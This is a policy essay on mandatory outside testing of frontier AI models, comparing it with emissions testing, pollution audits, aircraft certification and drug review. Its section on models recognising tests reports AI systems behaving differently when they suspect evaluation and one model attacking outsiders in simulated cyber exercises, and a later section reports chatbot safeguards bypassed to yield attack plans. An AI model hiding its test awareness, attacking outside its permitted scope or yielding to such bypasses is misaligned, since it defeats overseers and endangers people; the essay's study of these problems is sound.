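In the 2000s Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where the limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog, were much stricter than in Europe. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software monitored speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls in full. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

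The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed this while trying to show Europeans that diesels built for the stricter American market were clean on the road. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drive them around California in 2013. A BMW mostly kept within the limit. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both Volkswagens had passed in the California regulator's laboratory.

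Volkswagen blamed the high emissions on technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars the next spring and found that they still emitted too much. In September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesels, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software.

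European law had banned such software since 2007, but regulators had few ways to find it. They approved car types based on laboratory tests and rarely checked cars in use. On-road emissions tests became compulsory for new car types in September 2017. A new type-approval law, adopted in May 2018 and applied from September 2020, then added checks after approval. Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered in the previous year, and at least a fifth of the tests must cover emissions. The law also let the European Commission test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. It gave approval authorities access to the vehicle software they need to examine.

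Deliberate cheating was only part of the problem. Manufacturers had also spent years tuning engines to do well on a predictable test. In 2014 the same research group estimated that new diesels built to Europe's latest standard emitted on average about seven times the limit on the road.

### When a model recognises the test

Test scenarios often contain giveaways, such as a company with a bland name and no history, a dangerous file that is suspiciously easy to find, or a task that resembles one in a published test. Training on a large part of the internet exposes a model to a great deal of writing about AI testing, and a model trained to reason about its situation may use these clues to detect a test. Nobody has to program it to do so, whereas Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests using the steering wheel.

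To check whether a model recognised a test, researchers mainly read the reasoning it wrote before acting and ask it afterwards what it thought the task was for. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and asking may itself make it suspect one.

The best recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which studied the problem after a July 2026 testing incident involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a permitted target. They counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at why the models held back when they did not try.

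| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason in the model's reasoning when it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
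| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom would look the same on a certificate, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for stopping, but it and the other recent Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards.

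According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether Anthropic's newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. In AISI's published position, Järviniemi and colleagues write that they cannot confidently credit better alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend, because awareness rose at the same time. Both explanations could be partly true. Separating them would take tests that the newer models do not recognise, and those are getting harder to build.

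Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes nothing around it is real may attack because it thinks nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that using simulation kept the pre-release test from harming anyone. Connecting a model to the real internet makes a test more convincing but also lets the model reach real people.

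Testers can't rely on asking a model how it would behave. In simulated replays of the July incident, researchers gave Mythos 5 increasing evidence that the target was a real person. When asked, it answered more often that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 pieces of evidence, it kept attacking in every run.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. A mandate could adopt that rule and add that good behaviour counts for little when the model appears to have recognised the test. Evaluators would then report how often the model appeared to recognise the test alongside every result on its behaviour. A developer could try to lower that rate by training the model not to mention its suspicions, which would make recognition harder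 to detect, so evaluators would need to know about any such training.

### Covert tests of chatbots already in use

The closest thing to an on-road test of AI so far was run by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress. In spring 2026 its staff posed as ordinary users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that all four chatbots gave feasible information for planning an attack. Two gave it for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and two for an attack on the electrical grid, one using a drone and the other firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours. The requests triggered the chatbot's safeguards in every case, but the investigators always got past them with commonly known techniques.

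The investigators randomly assigned the chatbots to the two scenarios and ran the experiment once with each, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. GAO withheld the prompts and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

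One run per chatbot is far too few to rank them, and FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the comparison. GAO also did not describe a comparison group that used only a search engine. It acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the chatbots helped by turning it into a workable plan in hours instead of weeks or months. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their products. No law had required these models to pass an outside test, so the results can't show how well a mandate would have worked.

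Four runs are enough, though, to rule out the claim that the safeguards reliably stop a determined team. If the four were comparable attempts, four successes out of four would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 47%. Showing that a weakness is rare, rather than just that it exists, takes thousands of trials. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had already said that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse.

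The result also depended on whether one counted prompts or attackers. GAO discussed its more than 300 prompts with one of the companies, whose representatives said that a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. The safeguards did rather well when measured by prompts, but they failed when measured by attackers, because an attacker could keep trying until an attempt succeeded. A pass that reports how often safeguards held should therefore count whole campaigns by persistent testers, each with a stated amount of time and skill.

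Covert tests cost little, and a model is less likely to recognize a test run through an ordinary user account than one run in a laboratory. They are better for checking whether people can misuse a model than for checking how it behaves on its own, because a model working inside a company's systems is much harder to test without warning. A mandate could give its evaluators the legal right to run covert tests on any released model, as Europe now does with cars.

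### The danger of false assurance

Governor Newsom's worry about a "false sense of security" applies to every certificate. Volkswagen marketed its cars as "clean diesel", and buyers who cared about pollution had an official approval to reassure them. An AI pass could do more damage, because a hospital might skip its own checks if the government had already done some, and legislators might think they had dealt with the problem. On this view, a weak test is worse than none, because people would stay wary without a certificate.

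I think the objection is right about careless certificates and wrong about the alternative. 

Some people will trust AI even without a certificate. More than a billion people already use it, and most of what they know about its safety comes from the companies that sell it. Without official approval, Volkswagen would still have advertised its diesels as clean, and nobody would have had a legal limit to compare their emissions against.

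Careful wording helps only if people read it, and most will see a headline with the word "passed" in it. The law can restrict how developers use that word, and American rules for medical devices show how. Many devices reach the market through a shorter review called clearance, and a manufacturer that suggests clearance amounts to official approval is guilty of misbranding. A testing mandate could likewise forbid developers to advertise a pass without stating its limits, or to describe a tested model as government-approved.

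Nobody yet knows whether the public would understand assurance levels, but a cheap survey experiment could test this before the law takes effect. Researchers could show randomly chosen groups the same result worded as "safe", as "no evidence found of a serious hazard", or as a full statement like the one above. They could then ask each group how many dangerous models out of 100 the evaluators would miss and whether a company should still run its own checks. If people who read the full statement answer much as those who read "safe" do, the wording needs more work.

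## Choose the evaluators and decide who pays them

Soon after a failure, reporters will find out who paid the evaluators. If the developer did, a hazard the evaluators honestly missed will look like one they ignored to please a client, and people judge dishonesty much more harshly than error. Who pays may also affect how many hazards evaluators report.

A legislature can have government staff do the testing, let each developer hire an outside evaluator, have a regulator assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, or station evaluators inside the company. It should probably combine these options.

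### Government staff

Government testers do not depend on developers for business, so they can contradict a developer more freely. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could decline to attribute the good behaviour of Anthropic's newer models to better training without risking a future contract. Government testers can also use classified knowledge about weapons, and legislators can question them in public.

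Governments have serious difficulty recruiting evaluators, because developers want the same people and pay far more. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Several of them work at organisations that test AI models or certify products, so they are not neutral on this.

Public funding protects evaluators from the developer but not from the government, which also has interests of its own. Governments buy AI models for defence, and they want their own country's developers to stay ahead. A minister who wants a model released can put pressure on civil servants. Trust in a public agency can also differ greatly between political camps, as the polling on the FDA showed.

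### Evaluators whom the developer hires

When developers let outsiders see non-public information, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms rarely become public. Brundage and colleagues write that this gives developers substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. But the arrangement needs no new agency or public money, and a developer will share secrets more readily with an evaluator it chose.

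Evaluators who find too much risk not being invited back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member who has written legislation on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in". Her remark appears in Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), first published by CalMatters. The risk concerns access as well as money, since even a charity that takes no fee needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

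Other industries have had the same problem. The French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone, chose and paid its own certifier. One study compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

### Gujarat changes who picks and pays the auditor

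Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite that study in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They went further by changing the auditors' incentives in a two-year field experiment, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly outside audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and waste water. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years running, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, some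 auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
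- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were above it.

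| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors who invented a reading apparently chose one that would pass without looking suspiciously good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows.

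Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant it had been assigned than at one that had hired it. This is much the same as the result across all firms, so better auditors did not cause the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The average also depends on a few extreme plants, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

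Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants cleaned up if an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

### Which part of the package worked

Nobody knows which part of the new system improved the audits, because the plants in it got every part and the sample was too small to test each one separately. When auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, reported pollution at those plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, although something else may have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that after a back-check, auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system, probably because they realised that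 checks could happen there too. Higher pay alone is unlikely to have worked, because without checks an auditor could have kept the extra money without reporting more accurately.

The parts also seem to depend on one another. Suppose that an auditor gains *g* from a lenient report, that someone repeats the work with probability *q*, that the repeat exposes the leniency with probability *d*, and that exposure costs the auditor *L*. Honesty pays only if

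q × d × L > g

If evaluators face a 20% chance of a back-check, and a back-check exposes half of all lenient reports, the chance of exposure is 10%, so the penalty must be more than ten times the gain from leniency to deter it. If leniency brings in contracts worth $1 million, the penalty must exceed $10 million, which could bankrupt a small evaluator. Random assignment reduces the gain, because a reputation for leniency no longer wins work. Bribes are still possible, so random assignment needs checks as well. Neither assignment nor checks help if the fee is too low to pay for real tests.

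Gujarat's regulator adopted much of the package. Its 2015 guidelines require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that auditors now receive a predetermined fee. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the gains might shrink over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

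### What carries over to AI

The same firms wrote different reports depending on who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. AI evaluators may care more about their subject than pollution auditors do, but Bauer-Kahan's account suggests they also hold back, so a mandate shouldn't depend on evaluators being unusually brave.

Random assignment will be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second all measured the same pollutants in standard ways. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model for biological hazards, and they may not be good at testing for cyber hazards, so a regulator would need a separate pool for each specialism. If a pool holds only two evaluators, a developer can befriend both, and the regulator has to rely mainly on back-checks. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. For complex clients, Duflo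 and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year, so an AI regulator might keep an evaluator with one developer for several models and then assign at random again.

Back-checking is also more complicated for AI models. An engineering college can repeat a chimney reading with the same kind of instrument, but two competent teams may get different results from the same AI model because one writes better prompts or because the model's answers vary. A second team should therefore rerun a sample of the first team's recorded tests on the same version of the model, to catch fabricated or careless results, and separately try its own attacks, to find problems the first team lacked the skill to find. Evaluators' pay should depend on accuracy, not on the number of hazards they find, or they will be tempted to exaggerate.

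An AI developer that does not choose its evaluator can still obstruct the evaluation by providing slow connections, restricted accounts or incomplete records. The mandate therefore has to list the access that every assigned evaluator receives.

The experiment shows how to remove one of the most damaging accusations, that the developer paid for a passing result. It measured accuracy and pollution, not public opinion, so it can't show whether people will forgive an assigned evaluator that misses a problem.

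### How Boeing's employees helped certify the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Boeing chose and paid the roughly 1,500 employees who did this work, and an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's best-selling airliner.

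The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and moved the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could activate repeatedly and relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

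Some FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but key FAA certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known. The training officials had already agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials about the software.

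In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

In October 2019, a review panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about the MCAS software, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Information about the software had reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments, so nobody there saw the whole change. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA.

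Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf and assign its own safety advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these employees face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

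Boeing still pays these employees. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing had reorganised their management and reduced opportunities for interference. But it found that managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay.

Boeing's arrangement was weak in every respect by the Gujarat standard. The company picked and paid the checkers, and the FAA knew too little to check their work on MCAS. There is no comparison group, though, and the FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became much safer. Delegation seems most dangerous when the design is new, because the regulator may not know which questions to ask, and new AI models often have abilities that nobody has tested before.

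The failure also damaged the FAA's authority abroad. European regulators had relied heavily on its judgement, but they reviewed the MAX themselves before letting it fly again in January 2021.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, as Boeing's checkers did, but someone else should supervise and pay them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. It limits how long they stay at one site so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

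Embedding evaluators inside the developer makes particular sense for AI because a model can do harm before release, while the developer's own staff are using it. Embedded evaluators can examine versions that never go on sale and notice when the developer shortens a test to meet a deadline. They could also learn whether the developer had trained a model to stop mentioning that it recognised tests, which an outside tester might never discover.

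Support for embedded evaluation has grown quickly. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter on the practice, calling for standards for independent evaluators. The signatories include a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to Lost Coast Outpost. The same month, California Governor Newsom appointed an expert group to recommend by November whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

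The main risk is that embedded evaluators come to see things as the company does, because they eat lunch with its engineers and may hope to work there. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Strict confidentiality terms could also stop evaluators from reporting a hazard they know about.

Rotating evaluators helps, as do the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for people moving between developers and auditors. Embedded evaluators also need a guaranteed right to report to the regulator, and people who have never worked at the company should recheck their findings. But if the developer hires and pays the embedded evaluators, they will still be in much the same position as Boeing's checkers.

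### California's two laws

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that start to regulate the evaluators. SB 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models. According to a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, the framework is voluntary and starts on 1 January. The organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess.

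California's AB 1405 requires the state to open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit" from that date. Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

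The definition of a covered audit may leave a gap. The enacted wording is about compliance, so a team that only tests a model for dangerous abilities might not have to register. An earlier version of SB 813 also included assessments of a model against an advanced safety standard, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The 2029 date is also late, since developers will probably release several generations of models before then.

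The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California would add to the patchwork of rules by building its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and also asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. The association has a point about cost, since an evaluator might have to qualify separately in every state, but California could reduce the duplication by accepting a good national qualification once one exists.

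Judged by Gujarat's experience, the laws do the least about the most important problem, which is that a developer can choose the most lenient evaluator on the registry. A registry keeps out unqualified evaluators and lets the state remove dishonest ones. But Gujarat's old system already had certified auditors, technical requirements and penalties for false reports, and auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

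### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, engage an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and have a committee of each company's board review the auditors' reports. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

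Each company will hire its own auditor by 31 December, although Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The auditors will check the companies' controls against minimum standards that the companies write themselves. According to the timetable set out by Stan, the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put those standards in place, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

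| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat, new system | Random draw | Central fund | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings |
| Boeing before the 2020 law | Boeing | Boeing | A small FAA office |
| Boeing since the 2020 law | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing | The FAA, with its own advisers |
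| California's two laws | The developer | The developer, by contract | The state sets criteria and keeps a registry |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | A committee of the developer's board |

The accord resembles Gujarat's old system in how auditors are chosen and paid, but it has less legal force. The auditors may still do good work, because six famous companies attract far more scrutiny than a textile plant in Surat and a large audit firm has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives auditors stronger incentives in concentrated markets, but they add that recent American history suggests it isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

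Some improvements would not need a new law. A White House task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, already meets the companies to discuss the accord. The task force could ask the companies to accept auditors drawn by lot from an agreed list, pay a fixed fee into a shared account, and let a second team repeat some of the work. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. Under that system, companies kept paying their own auditors, but the new body could investigate and fine those auditors.

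### What a common fund would cost

Suppose that 20 frontier models a year need testing and that each test costs $600,000, the top of the range Brundage and colleagues give for a limited-assurance review. Testing would cost $12 million a year, and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests would add $2.4 million. Six developers sharing the bill equally would pay $2.4 million each. At $1 million per test, the low end for moderate assurance, they would pay $4 million each. The regulator would also have administrative costs. In 2025 the responsible state agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405, which required it only to enroll auditors and handle complaints about them, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

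These sums are small for companies that build frontier models. How the regulator collects the money matters more than the amount. The law should set the levy in advance, perhaps as a share of revenue, and make it payable whether or not the model passes. If developers paid per test, they would save money whenever they persuaded the regulator that a new version did not need testing.

A common fund doesn't remove industry influence altogether. Fees from drug and device companies provide nearly half of the FDA's budget, and the agency renegotiates them with industry every five years. A legislature can limit such bargaining by setting the funding formula in law and guaranteeing the fund for several years.

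The most promising arrangement gives most of the testing to private evaluators, whom the regulator picks at random and pays from the fund. Government staff would run the classified tests and recheck a random sample of the rest, which takes far fewer people than testing everything. Embedded evaluators, also paid from the fund, could join later. Developers will probably accept a registry and a standard fee more readily than random assignment and surprise checks. But nobody knows which part of the Gujarat package produced its results, so a legislature that drops the parts developers dislike can't count on getting the same results.

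## Set the time limit and the power to refuse release

Even independent, well-paid evaluators can't protect anyone if a model goes on sale before they finish, or if the developer can ignore what they find. A legislature has to decide how much power test results have over a release, and what happens if the time limit expires before testing is finished.

### Inform, delay or block

If test results are only advisory, the developer can release the model whatever the evaluators find. The developer then can't blame anyone else for the decision, and no official can hold a model back for political reasons. But if evaluators warn that a model helps novices make a pathogen, the developer releases it anyway, and someone uses it to make one, the public will learn that the government knew about the danger and had no power to stop the release.

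A test that can delay release allows time for repairs. American merger review works roughly this way. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials who want more information can extend the wait until 30 days after the companies supply it, but they have to persuade a court to stop the merger. Officials extend the wait for only a few per cent of deals.

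If a test can block release, a model that fails it stays off the market until the developer fixes the hazard, however long that takes. An unlimited power to delay release is in effect a power to block it, because officials can always ask for another test.

| Evaluators' power | If they find a serious hazard | If time runs out and silence means approval | If time runs out and silence means refusal |
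|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | The developer decides, knowing the findings | Release without findings | Release waits for the findings |
| Delay | Release waits a fixed period for repairs | Release, unless they extended the period in time | Release waits until they finish |
| Block | No release until the developer repairs it | Release, and the power to block lapses | No release until they finish |

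The rule for what happens when a regulator misses its deadline can matter more than its formal power to refuse. Until 1962, a company could start selling a new drug in the United States if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data unconvincing and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. By the time the company gave up in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to birth defects. A less persistent reviewer, or one with more applications to review, could have let the drug go on sale without deciding to approve it. Later in 1962, Congress required the FDA to approve each new drug before sale.

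AI evaluators will have queues too. Suppose one team needs 20 days per model, the law allows 30, and three developers submit models on the same day. The team finishes the first model on day 20, the second on day 40 and the third on day 60. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the second model goes on sale on day 30 half tested, and the third goes on sale that day untested. If it counts as refusal, the second model waits 10 extra days and the third waits 30, although nobody has found anything wrong with either. Developers do release models close together. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came out 17 days apart in June 2026.

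Whether an extra wait is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that the model is hazardous, *c* the chance that finishing the test would prevent the harm, *H* the cost of the harm and *C* the cost of each day's delay. Waiting *d* more days is worthwhile if

p × c × H > d × C

If the chance of a hazard is 5%, the chance of preventing the harm is 50%, the harm is worth $10 billion and delay costs $10 million a day, the left side comes to $250 million, enough to justify 25 days of delay. If the tests completed so far have cut the chance of a hazard to 0.5%, the left side falls to $25 million, enough for only two and a half days. These figures are invented, and *H* is particularly hard to estimate. But they suggest that no single rule about silence suits every model, and that a decision to extend should depend on what evaluators know by the deadline.

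### A proposal that lets late models through

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation that would make testing compulsory. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release and could recommend fixes, but it could not block a release. The developer would disclose the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

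In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan thinks disclosure before release and liability afterwards could work for most risks, but not for catastrophes, because compensation doesn't undo them. Khan also grants that the design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers.

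The proposal would also give developers a reason to oppose CAISI's budget or delay access, because they would benefit if the agency were understaffed. Still, OpenAI's underlying worry is reasonable, since an agency with too few staff could otherwise hold up a harmless model for months.

Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. A mandate could allow evaluators one 30-day extension if they list the unfinished tests. Any further extension would need a senior official's signature and a stated reason. Developers would know the longest normal wait in advance, and nobody could get a model released by overloading the evaluators.

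### What deadlines did to drug approval

Deadlines can do harm even when a missed deadline does not mean automatic approval. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for a promise of faster decisions. At the time of the main study of these deadlines, the FDA aimed to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law forced the agency to meet its targets, and missing one did not put a drug on the market. But the FDA depended on the fees and had to answer to Congress for delays.

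In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn modelled the timing of drug approvals and found that the new system had concentrated them in the weeks just before the deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
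|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If companies later withdrew 2% of the other drugs, a ratio of 5.5 would mean they withdrew about 10% of those approved just before a deadline. The confidence interval would range from 2.6% to 36%, which is wide because safety withdrawals are rare.

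In a letter to the same journal, FDA staff argued that the dataset contained errors and that corrected figures did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and replied that the link between deadlines and safety problems remained. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other researchers again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

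Difficult applications may take longer to review, so the riskiest drugs would reach the deadline even if nobody rushed. But the 2008 comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, and many of those were presumably difficult too. Since nobody assigned deadlines at random, the finding is a serious warning about rushed decisions but not a reliable estimate of how much harm they cause.

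### What evaluators can do in 30 days

The American executive order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a model. The unsigned draft had allowed 90, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Thirty days is about a tenth of the FDA's ordinary target for review time. FDA reviewers also judge trials the company has already finished, while AI evaluators have to produce much of the evidence themselves. On the scale Brundage and colleagues propose, a pass after 30 days can offer at most limited assurance.

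As a rough calculation, suppose that ten testers each make one determined attempt a day to get past the safeguards. In 30 days, about 20 of them working days, they make 200 attempts. If all of these fail, up to 1.5% of similar attempts could still succeed. Extending the testing to 90 days would lower that limit to about 0.5%, but so would hiring 30 testers instead of ten for the original 30 days. Hiring more people is much less help in speeding up a trial in which novices practise laboratory work for several weeks, or an investigation that starts from an unexpected result.

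The law can also stop developers from wasting the time available for testing. The 30 days should start only when evaluators have full access to the model, with the safeguards and tools it will have on release. If the developer makes a major change, the period should restart or be extended, as when the FDA adds up to three months to a review because a company has submitted important new data. Evaluators should have access to earlier versions during training so that they can start the slow tests before the 30 days begin.

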